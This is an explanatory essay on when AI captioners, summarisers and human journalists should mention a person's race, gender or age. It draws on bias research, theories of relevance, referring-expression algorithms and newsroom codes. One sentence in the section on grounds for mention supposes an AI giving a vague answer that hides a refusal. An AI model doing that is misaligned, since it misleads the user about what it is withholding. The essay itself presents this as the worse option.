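# When an AI should mention a person's race, gender or age in a description

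## The decision and the people it affects

When AI systems caption photographs, summarise documents or answer questions about the people in them, they either state a person's race, gender or age or leave it out. Newspapers, museums and people who write image descriptions for blind readers faced this choice long before AI developers did, and they disagree about it. One difficulty is that nobody can be certain of a stranger's identity from a photograph. Another is that readers make assumptions when a description leaves something out.

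Take a photograph of a doctor talking to a patient. The doctor is a Black woman in her thirties and the patient is a white man of about seventy. Here are three possible captions:

- A doctor talks to a patient.
- A Black doctor talks to a patient.
- A Black woman doctor in her thirties talks to a white male patient of about seventy.

Someone who cannot see the picture learns from "A doctor talks to a patient" what is going on, and tends to fill in the rest in predictable ways. Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues (2022), in *When a stereotype dumbfounds*, gave a nationally representative sample of Americans the old riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash, and whose surgeon then refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. 82% did not suggest that the surgeon was the boy's mother. About 80% of US surgeons are men, so the figure for "a doctor" might well be lower. Henri,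 Coates and Hubbard (2023), in *I am a scientist*, asked 161 bioscience students to picture the author of an invented reference, "Lee, M. (2019)", and over half assumed a male, Western author. In the interviews behind *The Impact of Patient Prejudice on Minoritized Female Physicians*, women described patients who assumed that a doctor would be a white man. Patients often mistook them for nurses, and some were told they looked "too young".

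Adding "Black" corrects one of those assumptions but not others. *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes* reviews research finding that people tend to imagine a man when they think of a Black or white person, though the tendency is weaker for an Asian person. So many readers will still picture a male doctor. The description doesn't state the patient's race, and the "White male norm hypothesis", set out in *Is what's unexpected undesirable?*, predicts that people will assume the social default. That assumption happens to be correct for this photograph. Some readers will also take "Black" to mean that race is relevant to the scene, since writers often name a category only when it departs from an assumed default (a habit called markedness).

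The longest caption leaves the reader with the least to guess. But it also contains six separate claims about two strangers, any of which could be wrong, and it draws attention to race, gender and age when a sighted person might have noticed the doctor's expression first. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) heard this worry in the interviews for *It's Complicated*, which included 25 people who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud. One participant, Sophie, feared that the describer's emphasis would bias readers: "you're not getting the same information as if you were just looking."

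The best caption depends on where the photograph appears. A short caption that omits race and gender is enough on a page of clinic opening hours, but in an article about Black women in medicine it leaves out the reason for showing the picture.

### Registering, inferring and mentioning

A model registers an attribute when its internal processing contains a signal that correlates with it. It infers the attribute when it reaches a conclusion such as "this is a woman", and mentions the attribute when it includes it in the output. An instruction like "ignore race" could refer to any of these steps, and one can happen without another.

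In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) compared how models describe a person with what they guess about the person's gender. They tested four vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The pictures showed faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, with no visible sign of gender. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models wrote "the person" or a similarly neutral term in essentially every case. When asked to guess "male" or "female" in one word, all four models called the hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of images, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. A neutral caption is therefore not evidence that the model has no guess about the person's gender.

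The researchers also compared each model's internal representation of patches of the image with lists of male words, such as "man" and "father", and female words, such as "woman" and "mother". For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the representations were closer to the female words in the middle layers of the network, but this difference collapsed before the output, which was mostly "male". The measure only captures similarity, which need not affect the answer. But when the researchers removed a gender direction from the middle layers, guesses of "female" became rarer, so the signal probably has some effect on the answer.

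It is also not always clear whether a description mentions a trait. Common advice is to describe what is visible and leave out the labels. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested whether this removes gender from a description. They collected 316 phrases for physical features and had 304 people in the US rate how likely someone would be to use each phrase to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person. They found that 53% of the phrases leaned significantly towards one gender. Many readers will assume that a caption mentioning "a chiseled jawline" describes a man, even if it doesn't use the word.

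### Three kinds of error

Over-mention means stating a person's race, gender or age when it does not matter for the purpose of the description. Examples are "A Black man reported the pothole," "the female pilot announced a delay" and "a 61-year-old won the raffle."

Under-mention is leaving out an attribute that matters, which can make an accurate description useless. For example, the caption "A child climbs some steps" leaves out race when the photograph shows the first Black pupil to enter an all-white school. "A runner passes an official" leaves out gender when the runner is the first woman to run in a men-only marathon, and "A worker carries bricks" leaves out age when the worker is a nine-year-old in a brickworks.

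Misattribution, stating an attribute the person does not have, has been documented for race, gender and age. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) shows a photograph of people watching a horse and carriage, which one model captioned as "a group of indians standing around in inflatable blue", though nobody in it fitted that description. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) describes a model that labelled a woman as a man because of a tie. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws on reports from 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI, a tool built on GPT-4 that describes users' photographs. The tool overestimated the age of one participant's daughter by a year. Another participant objected when it called someone "an old woman" because of grey hair alone, and would have preferred "a woman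 with grey hair".

Models misattribute some attributes more often than others. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests LLaVA, an openly available model, on close-cropped photographs of faces. Its answers matched the dataset's gender labels 96% of the time and the race labels 56% of the time. The race match was 99% for East Asian faces, 24% for Latino faces and 8% for Southeast Asian faces. With a looser crop that included some background, the match rose to 52% for Latino faces and fell from 80% to 62% for white faces, so the model was evidently using more than the face. The labels record how other people classified the faces, so even a perfect score would not mean that the model's answers matched how the people in the photographs identify.

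Reducing one kind of error can increase another. If a developer bans all mention of race, the AI will never state someone's race incorrectly, but it will also leave race out whenever it matters.

### The pronoun problem

A writer can describe a doctor in a photograph at length without mentioning the doctor's race or age. Gender is harder to avoid in English, because the description usually needs a pronoun by the second sentence, and both "he" and "she" indicate a gender.

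Describers can avoid this by repeating the noun or using singular "they". Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, report that the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York tells its describers to write "they, them" and "person" when they do not know someone's gender. This works, but it can be ambiguous. In "The doctor hands the patient their glasses", the glasses could belong to either person. Some people also object to neutral language. A few of the non-binary and transgender people whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted describers to get their gender right, as a form of affirmation. *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) proposes software that rewrites gendered English sentences with singular "they", and it calls inferring pronouns that nobody has supplied an "anti-goal".

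A gendered word can also change how readers picture someone else in the sentence. When Morehouse and colleagues replaced "son" with "child" in the surgeon riddle, the share of people who thought the surgeon might be the mother more than doubled. Using "daughter" helped less. So calling a patient "he" may make it a little harder for readers to imagine the doctor as a woman.

### Captions, summaries and conversations

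When an AI captions a picture, it infers any race, gender or age it mentions from how the person looks, unless text in or near the picture establishes it.

When an AI summarises a text, the text may already state a person's race, gender or age. If an article refers to "a 34-year-old Black surgeon", the model doesn't have to infer the surgeon's age or race, only decide whether to include them. It can still infer details the article doesn't give, for instance by calling "Dr Lee" "he" when the article doesn't state the doctor's gender.

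In a conversation, the user's request shows what the description is for. A user who asks what the missing person in a police appeal looks like is asking about age, among other things, but a user who asks whether a tie goes with a shirt is not. Users can also ask about anything the description leaves out. Eleven of the 14 people whom Xie and colleagues interviewed used Be My AI's "ask more" function, so a user there may need only one more question to get an omitted detail. Readers of alt text, the written description that accompanies an image on a web page, can't ask it a follow-up question.

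### Where a model's habits come from

A vision-language model joins a component that turns an image into numbers to a language model that turns those numbers into words. Developers train it in stages. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the first two, pretraining and instruction tuning. In pretraining, developers feed the model large numbers of images with captions, often from the web, and adjust it until it predicts the captions well. In instruction tuning, they train it on example exchanges about images. Many developers then have people compare pairs of answers, and train the model further so that it gives the preferred kind more often. The model learns when to state a person's race from the practice of the people who wrote the captions and judged the answers, so nobody has to write a rule about it.

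That practice was already uneven among human captioners. In COCO, a standard collection of photographs with five human-written captions each, Zhao and colleagues found that captioners stated race for 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white. Both rates are low, but the first is eighteen times the second. The researchers also trained six captioning models on the collection. These were 2021 systems, far weaker than today's. The older ones produced no racial terms, while one newer model picked up the human habit. It used racial or cultural terms for only 14 images, but for ten of those no human captioner had used any.

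Evidence from larger datasets is less direct, because it comes from models that don't write captions. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a huge web collection of images and text by perceived gender and race. How often each gender appeared alongside other things in that data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two models, CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images.

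Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared one model before and after instruction tuning and found that the female signal faded in the late layers of both versions, but more strongly in the tuned one. Pretraining had set the pattern and tuning strengthened it. Tuning may therefore affect what a model mentions more than what it registers, though a comparison on one model cannot establish this.

### Whose interests count

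The reader, the person described, whoever published the image or text, and the developer of the system all have a stake in a description. Facebook had to consider all four when it launched automatic alt text in 2016. According to Hanley and colleagues, the company worried about offensive labels for the people in photographs, and worried that blind users, unable to check a description, would make embarrassing comments based on a wrong one. It also wondered whether machine-written text would intrude on the uploader's ownership of a picture. Any policy the company chose would apply at enormous scale, since users were uploading some 350 million images a day by the time Hanley and colleagues wrote. Facebook decided to leave out words such as "woman" and "man". This avoided labeling people's gender wrongly, but it also withheld from blind readers a fact that sighted users could usually see at a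 glance.

Such an omission can cause real problems for readers. A Black DeafBlind man who appears as Blue in the interviews by Bennett and colleagues once got into an argument online with an activist he followed. She told him he was being typical of a man talking to a woman, but he had not known she was a woman. He might have learned this from a description of her profile picture. A participant in the study by Xie and colleagues was glad that Be My AI described her friend as East Asian, saying, "as a blind person, you don't know that all the time."

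Creo, another person Bennett and colleagues interviewed, is neither a man nor a woman. Seeing AI, Microsoft's description app, has sometimes labelled Creo a 35-year-old woman and sometimes a 50-year-old man. Software that guesses gender from a photograph might have helped Blue, but it is wrong about Creo whenever it picks "man" or "woman".

All 25 participants in that study used screen readers, and all were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, which made them more likely than most to be mislabelled. They therefore had a stake in both sides of the conflict. The interviewers asked them to weigh access against the risk of misrepresentation. Six still wanted companies to release AI descriptions of appearance, nine thought design changes could ease their concerns, and ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate given discrimination in society.

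## What makes an attribute relevant

An obvious rule is to mention a person's race, gender or age when it is relevant and omit it otherwise, and many newsrooms have a rule like this. The rule only helps if people agree on what "relevant" means, and philosophers and linguists have proposed several accounts.

### Three accounts of relevance

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) described conversation as a cooperative activity with a purpose that the participants accept. He listed maxims that he thought speakers generally follow. Under the maxims of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant", and Grice admitted that this wording concealed problems he found very difficult.

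The maxims matter because listeners look for a reason when a speaker seems to break one. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener may conclude from the remark about prison that the friend is easily tempted. Grice called this kind of unstated message an implicature.

In "A Black man reported the pothole," the man's race has nothing to do with the pothole, but a reader who assumes the writer mentioned it for a reason will look for a connection and may invent one. Grice was unsure whether giving too much information breaks a rule or just wastes time. But he noted that it can mislead people who assume there is a point to it, and with race, misleading readers seems much worse than wasting their time.

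Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, agree that people expect speakers to be relevant, but they don't think maxims are needed to explain this. On their account, information is relevant to someone when it combines with what that person already knows to make a worthwhile difference, for instance by settling a doubt or correcting a mistaken impression. It is more relevant the more difference it makes and the less effort it takes to process. They imagine Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, asking her host what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46", which is logically equivalent but requires arithmetic.

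In Wilson and Sperber's theory, relevance is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Most people who heard Morehouse and colleagues' surgeon riddle did not think of a woman, so the word "woman" in a caption would correct a mistaken impression for many readers. Some people argue from this that unexpected attributes deserve mention more than expected ones. But a reader might also conclude from the word "woman" that gender played some part in the scene. If it didn't, that conclusion is false, and Wilson and Sperber do not count false conclusions as a benefit. The same word can therefore both inform and mislead a reader, and the theory has no units for weighing the two effects, since they think relevance can be compared in some cases but not in all.

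Their account also covers omissions. Readers can assume that a writer has given the most relevant information the writer was able and willing to give. Someone who says she has written a third of her paper implies that she hasn't written more. Similarly, if a website's captions usually state race when a person is Black, readers can reasonably take a caption that doesn't mention race to mean that the person isn't Black.

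A third account comes from linguistics. In *Information structure in discourse*, Roberts (2012) argues that people organise a conversation around questions, often unspoken, and that their practical goals determine which questions they take up. An assertion is relevant if it at least partly answers the current "question under discussion". This explains why the best caption for the photograph of the doctor depends on the page. Someone reading a clinic's opening hours wants to know when they can see a doctor, and the doctor's race doesn't help answer that. It does help someone reading about Black women in medicine, who wants to know who these women are.

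Roberts defines relevance for whole assertions, but a description usually mentions race, gender or age as part of a larger assertion. "A Black doctor talks to a patient" answers the question "What is happening?" even though the word "Black" doesn't help answer it. *Notions of at-issueness* points out that a sentence usually conveys several propositions, and only some of them address the question. To test whether an attribute is relevant, a describer therefore has to treat it as a separate claim ("The doctor is Black") and ask whether that claim helps answer the question.

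The accounts can disagree. Suppose a patient reading the clinic's page would feel more comfortable with a Black doctor. For Wilson and Sperber, the doctor's race is relevant to that patient, whatever the page is for. For Roberts, it is irrelevant until the patient raises the question, because she ties relevance to a shared question. Grice would probably agree with her, since his maxims refer to an accepted purpose. An AI that writes one caption for thousands of strangers can usually guess what a page is for, but not what each reader wants to know, so Roberts's account is easier to apply. In a private conversation, the AI may know enough about the user to apply Wilson and Sperber's.

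### An algorithm for picking someone out

The computer scientists Dale and Reiter (1994) turned part of this theory into a procedure in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*. They wanted a program to produce phrases, such as "the black dog", that let a listener identify an object. A literal reading of Grice suggests using the shortest phrase that works, but finding it can take a lot of computation. If identifying the object takes four of 20 available attributes, a simple search has to check over 6,000 descriptions.

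People don't seem to search like this. When psychologists show someone a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, and ask for a description of the bird, the answer is generally "the white bird", though "the bird" would be enough. Eye-tracking experiments suggest that people start speaking before they have looked at all the alternatives. Dale and Reiter therefore designed the Incremental Algorithm, which goes through the attributes one at a time in a fixed order. It needs a target, a "contrast set" of other things that the listener might confuse with the target, and an ordered list of attributes. It then works as follows:

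1. Take the next attribute on the list, starting with its everyday value ("dog", not "chihuahua"). Choose a more specific value only if it rules out more of the contrast set.
2. If the value rules out anything that is still in the contrast set, add it to the description and remove whatever it rules out. Otherwise, skip it.
3. If the contrast set still has members, go back to step 1. If the list runs out first, the algorithm fails.
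4. When the contrast set is empty, add a noun if the description doesn't have one yet, and stop.

The algorithm never deletes an attribute that turns out to be unnecessary. If colour comes first on the list, "white" rules out the black cup and "bird" then rules out the white cup, so the algorithm produces "the white bird", as people do.

Now take a photograph of three people, in which an AI has to refer to the first:

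| | Gender | Age | Jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | woman | middle-aged | red |
| Second person | man | elderly | green |
| Third person | boy | teenage | blue |

If gender comes first on the list, it alone rules out the other two people. The algorithm then adds the noun "person", and since English has a single word for a female person, the description is "the woman". If the jacket comes first, "red" rules out the other two and the description is "the person in the red jacket". If age comes first, the description is "the middle-aged person".

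All three descriptions are true, and each identifies the target with a single attribute, so the facts in the photograph don't favour one over another. Dale and Reiter point out the same effect in their own example, where "the black dog" becomes "the small dog" if size comes before colour. This hardly matters with dogs, but when the list is used to describe people, whoever writes it makes a value choice within a technical procedure by deciding whether gender should be considered first or last.

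An attribute late on the list, such as gender, can still be used, but only when the earlier ones don't single out the person. Suppose the teenage boy is also wearing a red jacket. If the jacket comes first on the list, "red" now rules out only the elderly man. If gender is next, the result is "the woman in the red jacket". If age is next, the result is "the middle-aged person in the red jacket", and gender is left out.

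The noun is also a choice. The algorithm always includes one, even when it doesn't help to identify anybody, and the example above works because the system classifies everyone as a "person". If it had classified people as "woman", "man" and "boy", the jacket-first list would have produced "the woman in the red jacket" for the original photograph. Dale and Reiter recommend everyday nouns because readers look for a reason behind an unusual one. For example, "Look at the pit bull" suggests that the breed matters. Some readers may similarly wonder why a writer who used "person" avoided "woman".

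### Who sets the order

Dale and Reiter thought that developers should usually set the order of attributes by studying what people in a particular field prefer. Their own list, for a system that wrote help texts about electronic machinery, began with type, colour and label. Following people's preferences makes sense because, if listeners look for an explanation whenever a phrase is unexpected, the expected phrase is the least likely to mislead.

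People are inconsistent about which attributes they mention when describing others. The human captioners studied by Zhao and colleagues stated race far more often for Black people than for white people, and a system that copied them would repeat that imbalance.

People also change their preferences to suit the listener. In *Color blindness and interracial interaction* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), white participants described other people to a partner in a matching task. They were less likely to mention race if the partner was Black than if the partner was white, and they communicated and performed worse as a result. *The impact of social norms on navigating race* (Meyers, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes avoiding the subject of race as a prevailing social norm in the United States. Putting race at the end of the list would follow that norm, but the matching task suggests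 that it would make communication worse when race is an efficient way to tell people apart.

Today's vision-language models have no list of preferred attributes for anyone to inspect. They learn their preferences in training, and not always well. In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that leading models produced descriptions that fitted more than one thing in the picture or included irrelevant detail.

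*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) trained a model using a simulated listener, which estimated where a person would look as each word arrived. The average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0, while human listeners found the right target 80.0% of the time, up from 75.2%. This kind of training rewards whatever leads the listener to the target efficiently. If gender does that, the model will presumably learn to mention gender first, even if nobody decided that it should.

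### Four grounds for mentioning an attribute

The Incremental Algorithm only covers phrases used solely to identify something. Dale and Reiter illustrate this limit with a room containing one table. "Sit by the brown wooden table" is odd there, because the listener may wonder why the colour matters. "Sit by the newly painted table" also says more than the listener needs to find the table, but it is fine because it warns the listener not to touch it. Descriptions of people also serve other purposes, and at least four of these can make race, gender or age relevant.

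An attribute can be relevant because it helps pick someone out. This applies only if the reader would otherwise confuse the person with somebody else who is present or under discussion. In a photograph of only one person, no attribute is relevant for this reason.

An attribute can also be relevant because it helps explain an event. If a photograph of the first Black pupil at an all-white school also shows a shouting crowd, the child's race helps explain the scene because the crowd is reacting to it, so the caption needs to mention the school's history as well. Writers can easily misuse this reason, because readers tend to treat any attribute mentioned as an explanation. "A 78-year-old driver hit a lamp post" can lead readers to blame the driver's age, even if the road was icy. A writer who includes an attribute for this reason should be able to say how it contributed to the event.

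An attribute may also be relevant because it affects a decision. Suppose the dose of a drug depends on the patient's age, and an AI summarises the patient's notes for the doctor who will prescribe it. If the summary omits the age, the doctor may prescribe the wrong dose. The decision also determines how precise the summary should be. If the dose changes at 65, the summary should say "67" rather than "elderly". If the dose depends on weight instead, the summary should give the weight so that the doctor doesn't have to estimate it from age.

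Finally, an attribute is relevant when the user asks about it, for example by asking how old the man in a photograph looks. The AI may not be able to know the answer. Grice described this kind of clash, in which a speaker can't give enough information without saying something they lack adequate evidence for. He also described speakers who openly opt out, for example by saying that their lips are sealed. An AI that says it can't tell, or that it won't answer, misleads the user less than one that gives a vague answer and hides the refusal.

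### Hard cases

A missing-person notice is meant to pick someone out, and the contrast set is everyone a passer-by might see. Race, gender and age can each rule out a large share of those people. A red jacket can too, but the missing person may take it off, so the clothing-first order that suited the photograph would be a poor choice here. A passer-by must also be able to perceive the attributes. Dale and Reiter make this point about machinery, where mentioning a part's manufacturer is no use if the listener would have to dismantle the part to find out. Nobody can see that a stranger is 34 or identifies as Latino, so "looks about thirty" and a description of the person's skin and hair are more useful, though they may fit more people.

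When a woman becomes the first to hold an office, her gender explains why the appointment is news. A year later, in a report on her budget, it probably explains nothing, because readers want to know what will happen to their taxes. Regular readers also know her gender already, so Wilson and Sperber would expect them to gain nothing from hearing it again. It could become relevant again in an article about how her party chooses its candidates. The describer therefore has to judge each story separately, even when the person is the same. The budget report will still reveal her gender if it calls her "she", but it doesn't need to call her "the female minister".

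Relevance is harder to judge for a photograph of a busy street that comes with no article, caption or question from a user, because none of the four grounds applies. Grice allowed for purposes so vague that they leave the participants a great deal of freedom, as in casual conversation. On Roberts's account, the question that remains is the "Big Question", "What is the way things are?" The race, gender and age of every pedestrian are part of the answer, so relevance to that question doesn't help a describer choose what to mention.

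Wilson and Sperber's account does a little better, because it considers the reader's effort. Individual labels for forty pedestrians would take a long time to read and tell most readers very little, whereas "a crowd of mostly elderly people" is short and may reveal something about the place. Human practice doesn't provide a standard either. In *Talking about other people*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018) found that crowd-workers labelled people so inconsistently in two large collections of image descriptions that it was unclear how a system trained on those labels should describe anyone. For a crowd like this, a describer needs a default based on something other than relevance, such as fairness between groups or the preferences of blind readers.

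Suppose a company's diversity page has a stock photo of a young Black woman and an elderly white man working at a desk. The company chose the photo to give an impression of who works there, so their race, gender and age are relevant even though the reader doesn't need them to tell the two people apart or to understand an event. The description "Two people work at a desk" would leave out what the photo is meant to show.

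People in stock photos usually don't work for the companies that use them. A job applicant who reads a full description may conclude that the company employs people like these. If that's false, the description has misled the applicant in the company's favor. If the describer knows the picture is a stock photo, saying so largely solves this. The applicant then learns what impression the company wants to make without mistaking it for evidence about the staff.

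### Whose purpose counts

The company and the applicant want different things from the same picture, which raises a general objection to relevance tests. An attribute is relevant only to some purpose, so whoever chooses the purpose controls what the description mentions. Suppose an employer who prefers young staff asks an AI to summarise job applications and include each applicant's age. The ages would affect the employer's decision and answer the request, so two of the four grounds apply. Wilson and Sperber's theory can't exclude the ages, because it describes how people process information, not what they ought to want.

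Requiring the purpose to be shared doesn't help the applicants, because the conversation is between the employer and the AI. Grice's maxims serve a purpose that the participants accept, and Roberts says that people can refuse a question much as they can refuse a command, but the applicants are not participants. Cooperation also doesn't guarantee good intentions. In Grice's example, two people mend a car together, although each may be planning to drive off and leave the other stranded.

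A better reply treats the choice of purpose as a separate, ethical decision. Grice kept moral and social maxims apart from conversational ones. Once someone has chosen the purpose, whether an attribute is relevant to it is often a question of fact. The doctor's race, for example, doesn't help anyone find out when the clinic opens. On this view, the AI should leave age out of the employer's summary because the purpose is unacceptable, even though age is relevant to it. Relevance is then necessary but not enough to justify mentioning an attribute, and the describer should leave out any attribute that serves no purpose they would be willing to defend.

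This reply seems right, but it assumes that the describer knows the purpose. A person writing a newspaper caption usually does, but a model given only a photograph has to infer it, and different inferences can produce different captions. Developers can make this easier by giving the model the surrounding page or by letting it prompt the user for the purpose. When they do neither, whose purpose the caption serves depends on the model's default behavior.

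## How newsrooms decide

Two editors can agree on the purpose of a crime report and still disagree about whether mentioning the suspect's ethnicity serves it. Press bodies have written rules for such cases. Most of the rules concern race, and several deal mainly with crime.

### The written tests

The Associated Press (AP) is an American news agency whose stylebook many other newsrooms follow. Until 2019, the stylebook's entry on race only listed occasions when race was pertinent: groundbreaking events, police searches with a detailed description, and demonstrations or disturbances involving race or civil rights. Paula Froke, the stylebook's lead editor, thought the list was both too broad and too narrow, according to CJR's *AP updates guidance on mentions of race, accent marks, and more* (2019). AP kept the list but added a general rule that journalists should leave out a person's race or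 ethnicity unless it is "clearly relevant and that relevance is explicit in the story". The New York Times already had a similar rule.

To pass AP's test, a writer must state the reason for mentioning race as well as have one. Suppose a newspaper writes that "a Black surgeon has won the city's medal for medicine". If the committee had passed over Black surgeons for ninety years, her race is relevant, but the sentence fails the test until the writer adds that history. That history also tells readers why the writer mentioned race, so they don't have to guess. WashU, a university in St. Louis, gives its writers AP's examples of groundbreaking events, and each includes the reason for the description. Barack Obama was the first Black US president, and Jeremy Lin was the first American-born NBA player of Chinese or Taiwanese descent.

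Many British newspapers follow the Editors' Code of Practice (2026), and a regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), rules on complaints under it. Under Clause 12, newspapers must avoid "prejudicial or pejorative reference" to a person's race, sex or disability, among other characteristics. They must also leave out details of race, religion, gender identity and several other characteristics unless these are "genuinely relevant to the story". Glover, an IPSO policy officer, points out in *How Clause 12 (Discrimination) works* that the clause has no public interest exception, so an editor can't use the public interest to justify printing an irrelevant ethnicity, as they could to justify intruding on someone's privacy.

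IPSO decides what counts as "genuinely relevant" case by case. Its guidance for journalists, *Sex and gender identity*, suggests that a person's gender identity could be relevant if it puts a quotation in context or explains why an article includes a source. Clause 12 is looser than AP's rule in one respect, because the article doesn't have to tell readers why it mentions the detail. The editor may only have to give the reason later, if somebody complains.

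Clause 12 also protects only individuals. Press Gazette reports that organisations representing Muslims, Jews, and Gypsies and Travellers, among others, asked for it to cover groups too, but leading editors refused. The clause therefore doesn't stop a newspaper from giving its readers a false idea of who commits crime by mentioning ethnicity in twenty reports, with a plausible reason each time and without wronging any of the people described.

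In Germany the main concern is the effect on the group. The German Press Council used to let newspapers mention a suspect's minority background only if it helped readers understand the event. In March 2017 it replaced that test with a revised Guideline 12.1 (Deutscher Presserat, *Plenum beschließt neue Richtlinie 12.1*, 2017). Editors should now normally leave out a suspect's or offender's membership of an ethnic, religious or other minority unless there is a "justified public interest" in it, and should bear in mind that a mention could stir up prejudice. The Council stresses that this is not a ban and that editors must make a responsible decision in each case.

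To help them, the Council lists seven situations that can justify a mention, in Deutscher Presserat's *Praxis-Leitsätze Richtlinie 12.1 des Pressekodex*:

- The crime is especially serious or unusual, such as terrorism, murder or torture.
- A larger group committed it, and a considerable share of the group have the same background. The example is New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne.
- The offender's life history matters to the report, as when a refugee had already committed similar crimes on the way to Germany.
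- The report is itself about a link between a group and a type of crime.
- The offender used the structures of the group to commit the crime, for instance by relying on a clan's code of silence.
- The background changed how the authorities treated the suspect. For example, a judge ordered custody because a foreign citizen could flee abroad more easily.
- The background became an issue at the trial, as when the defence asks for a lighter sentence because the accused followed a group's traditions for settling conflicts.

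The seriousness of the crime is an odd item on this list. In the other six situations, the person's background has some connection to the crime, the investigation or the trial. Ethnicity is no more relevant to a murder than to a burglary, though more people want to know the murderer's. The Council says curiosity is not a suitable standard, so it is hard to see what else justifies this item.

The Council also describes three warning signs: the mention serves only to stereotype or disparage a group, it is too prominent (in a headline, for example), or it is there purely for style. Editors can't excuse a mention by pointing out that the police made it first. The Council considers it "always helpful" if readers can tell from the article why the editors decided as they did, whereas AP requires this.

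Broadcasters worry about accuracy as well as relevance. The Radio Television Digital News Association, an American body for broadcast and digital journalists, updated its *Guidelines for Racial Identification* in February 2026. It warns that police may be guessing when they state someone's race during breaking news. A journalist who is unsure should ask the person or, if that isn't possible, the family, and should consider leaving race out if neither can confirm it. The association tells journalists not to publish assumptions based on "appearance, community, name, or hearsay". Its one exception is for emergency alerts, such as those for abducted children, which broadcasters should pass on unchanged because speed matters most.

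For social media posts, the BBC's *Language checklist* tells staff to check how people identify and which pronouns they use. It advises staff who can't ask to look for an answer in the person's recent public activity.

### Looser rules for gender and age

The same organisations have much less to say about gender and age:

| | Race or ethnicity | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Stylebook | Only if clearly relevant, with the relevance explicit | Neutral terms where possible | A specific age, when relevant, instead of "elderly" |
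| Editors’ Code of Practice | Only if genuinely relevant | No pejorative reference to sex; gender identity only if genuinely relevant | Not listed |
| Deutscher Presserat, on crime | Normally left out unless there is a justified public interest | General ban on discrimination | Not listed |
| RTDNA, on racial identification | Confirm with the person or family, or consider leaving it out | Not covered | Not covered |

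A British newspaper doesn't have to show that a person's sex is relevant before stating it. This is probably unavoidable, since an article that uses "he" or "she" already states the person's sex. AP has concentrated on gendered wording. WashU's *Gender neutral language* cites AP's advice to write "search" instead of "manhunt" and "police officer" instead of "policeman".

Older AP guidance also asked writers to apply the same standards to men and women when deciding whether to mention looks or family, according to Writing Explained's *AP Style Women*. One of its examples of what to avoid calls Golda Meir, then Israel's prime minister, "a doughty grandmother" in a report of what she told the Egyptians, though being a grandmother had nothing to do with her message. A writer can check for this mistake by asking whether the report would have called a male prime minister a grandfather.

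AP prefers stating a person's age as a number to using a label such as "elderly", which is vague and means different things to different readers, as CJR (2020) explains. WashU's *Age Inclusive Language Guidelines* (2022) reproduces AP's example, in which a headline about a fatal attack refers to a "woman, 89" rather than an "elderly woman". The number is more precise, but the headline still needs a reason to mention her age, which is presumably that it suggests how vulnerable she was. Journalism textbooks sometimes apply the relevance test to age directly. University of Arkansas' *Proper Word Choice* tells students to mention race, age or sex only when relevant, and one of its examples is a new president of the American Association of Retired Persons.

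### Describing a suspect

Newsrooms most often have to decide whether to mention race when they report police appeals, which AP lists among the occasions when race can be pertinent. But many newsrooms print a suspect's race only if there is enough other detail to identify someone. The National Association of Black Journalists tells writers to leave race out of a police description unless the report is "highly detailed". The Diversity Style Guide's *race* entry gives complexion, facial features, distinguishing marks and tattoos as examples of useful detail. A description with only a few details, such as height and dark clothes, is too vague.

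A critical essay by Poynter (2002), a journalism institute, opens with an example of the problem, a newspaper description from March 1998. The suspect was about 5 feet 8, "a thin, black male, 20 to 30 years old", and probably rode a bicycle around the neighbourhood.

Suppose this description appeared in a city of 600,000 people, a quarter of them Black. The city would have about 75,000 Black men and boys. If one in seven is aged 20 to 30, about 10,700 remain. If half of those are close enough to 5 feet 8 and a third of that half are thin, the description still fits about 1,800 men. The bicycle barely narrows the group, because the suspect only "probably" uses one and many other people do too. These figures are invented, but with any realistic figures the description would still fit far too many men to identify the suspect. Without other evidence, a reader who sees a man matching the description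 has at most a 1 in 1,800 chance of having found the suspect.

Neighbours may watch the other 1,799 men who fit the description, or call the police on them. Many readers will remember only that the suspect was Black, which widens the group further. The newspaper has given its readers a reason to be wary of thousands of people while barely helping them find the suspect.

Here is a description of the same man that readers could use:

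> Police are looking for a thin Black man in his twenties, about 5 feet 8, with a scar through his left eyebrow and a swallow tattooed on his neck. He was last seen near the bus station on Tuesday night, riding a yellow bicycle with a child seat.

If one man in 200 has such a scar and one in 500 has such a tattoo, and the two are unrelated, only one man in 100,000 has both. Among 1,800 men, the expected number of other matches is about 0.02. Someone who sees a man with both features has a good reason to call the police.

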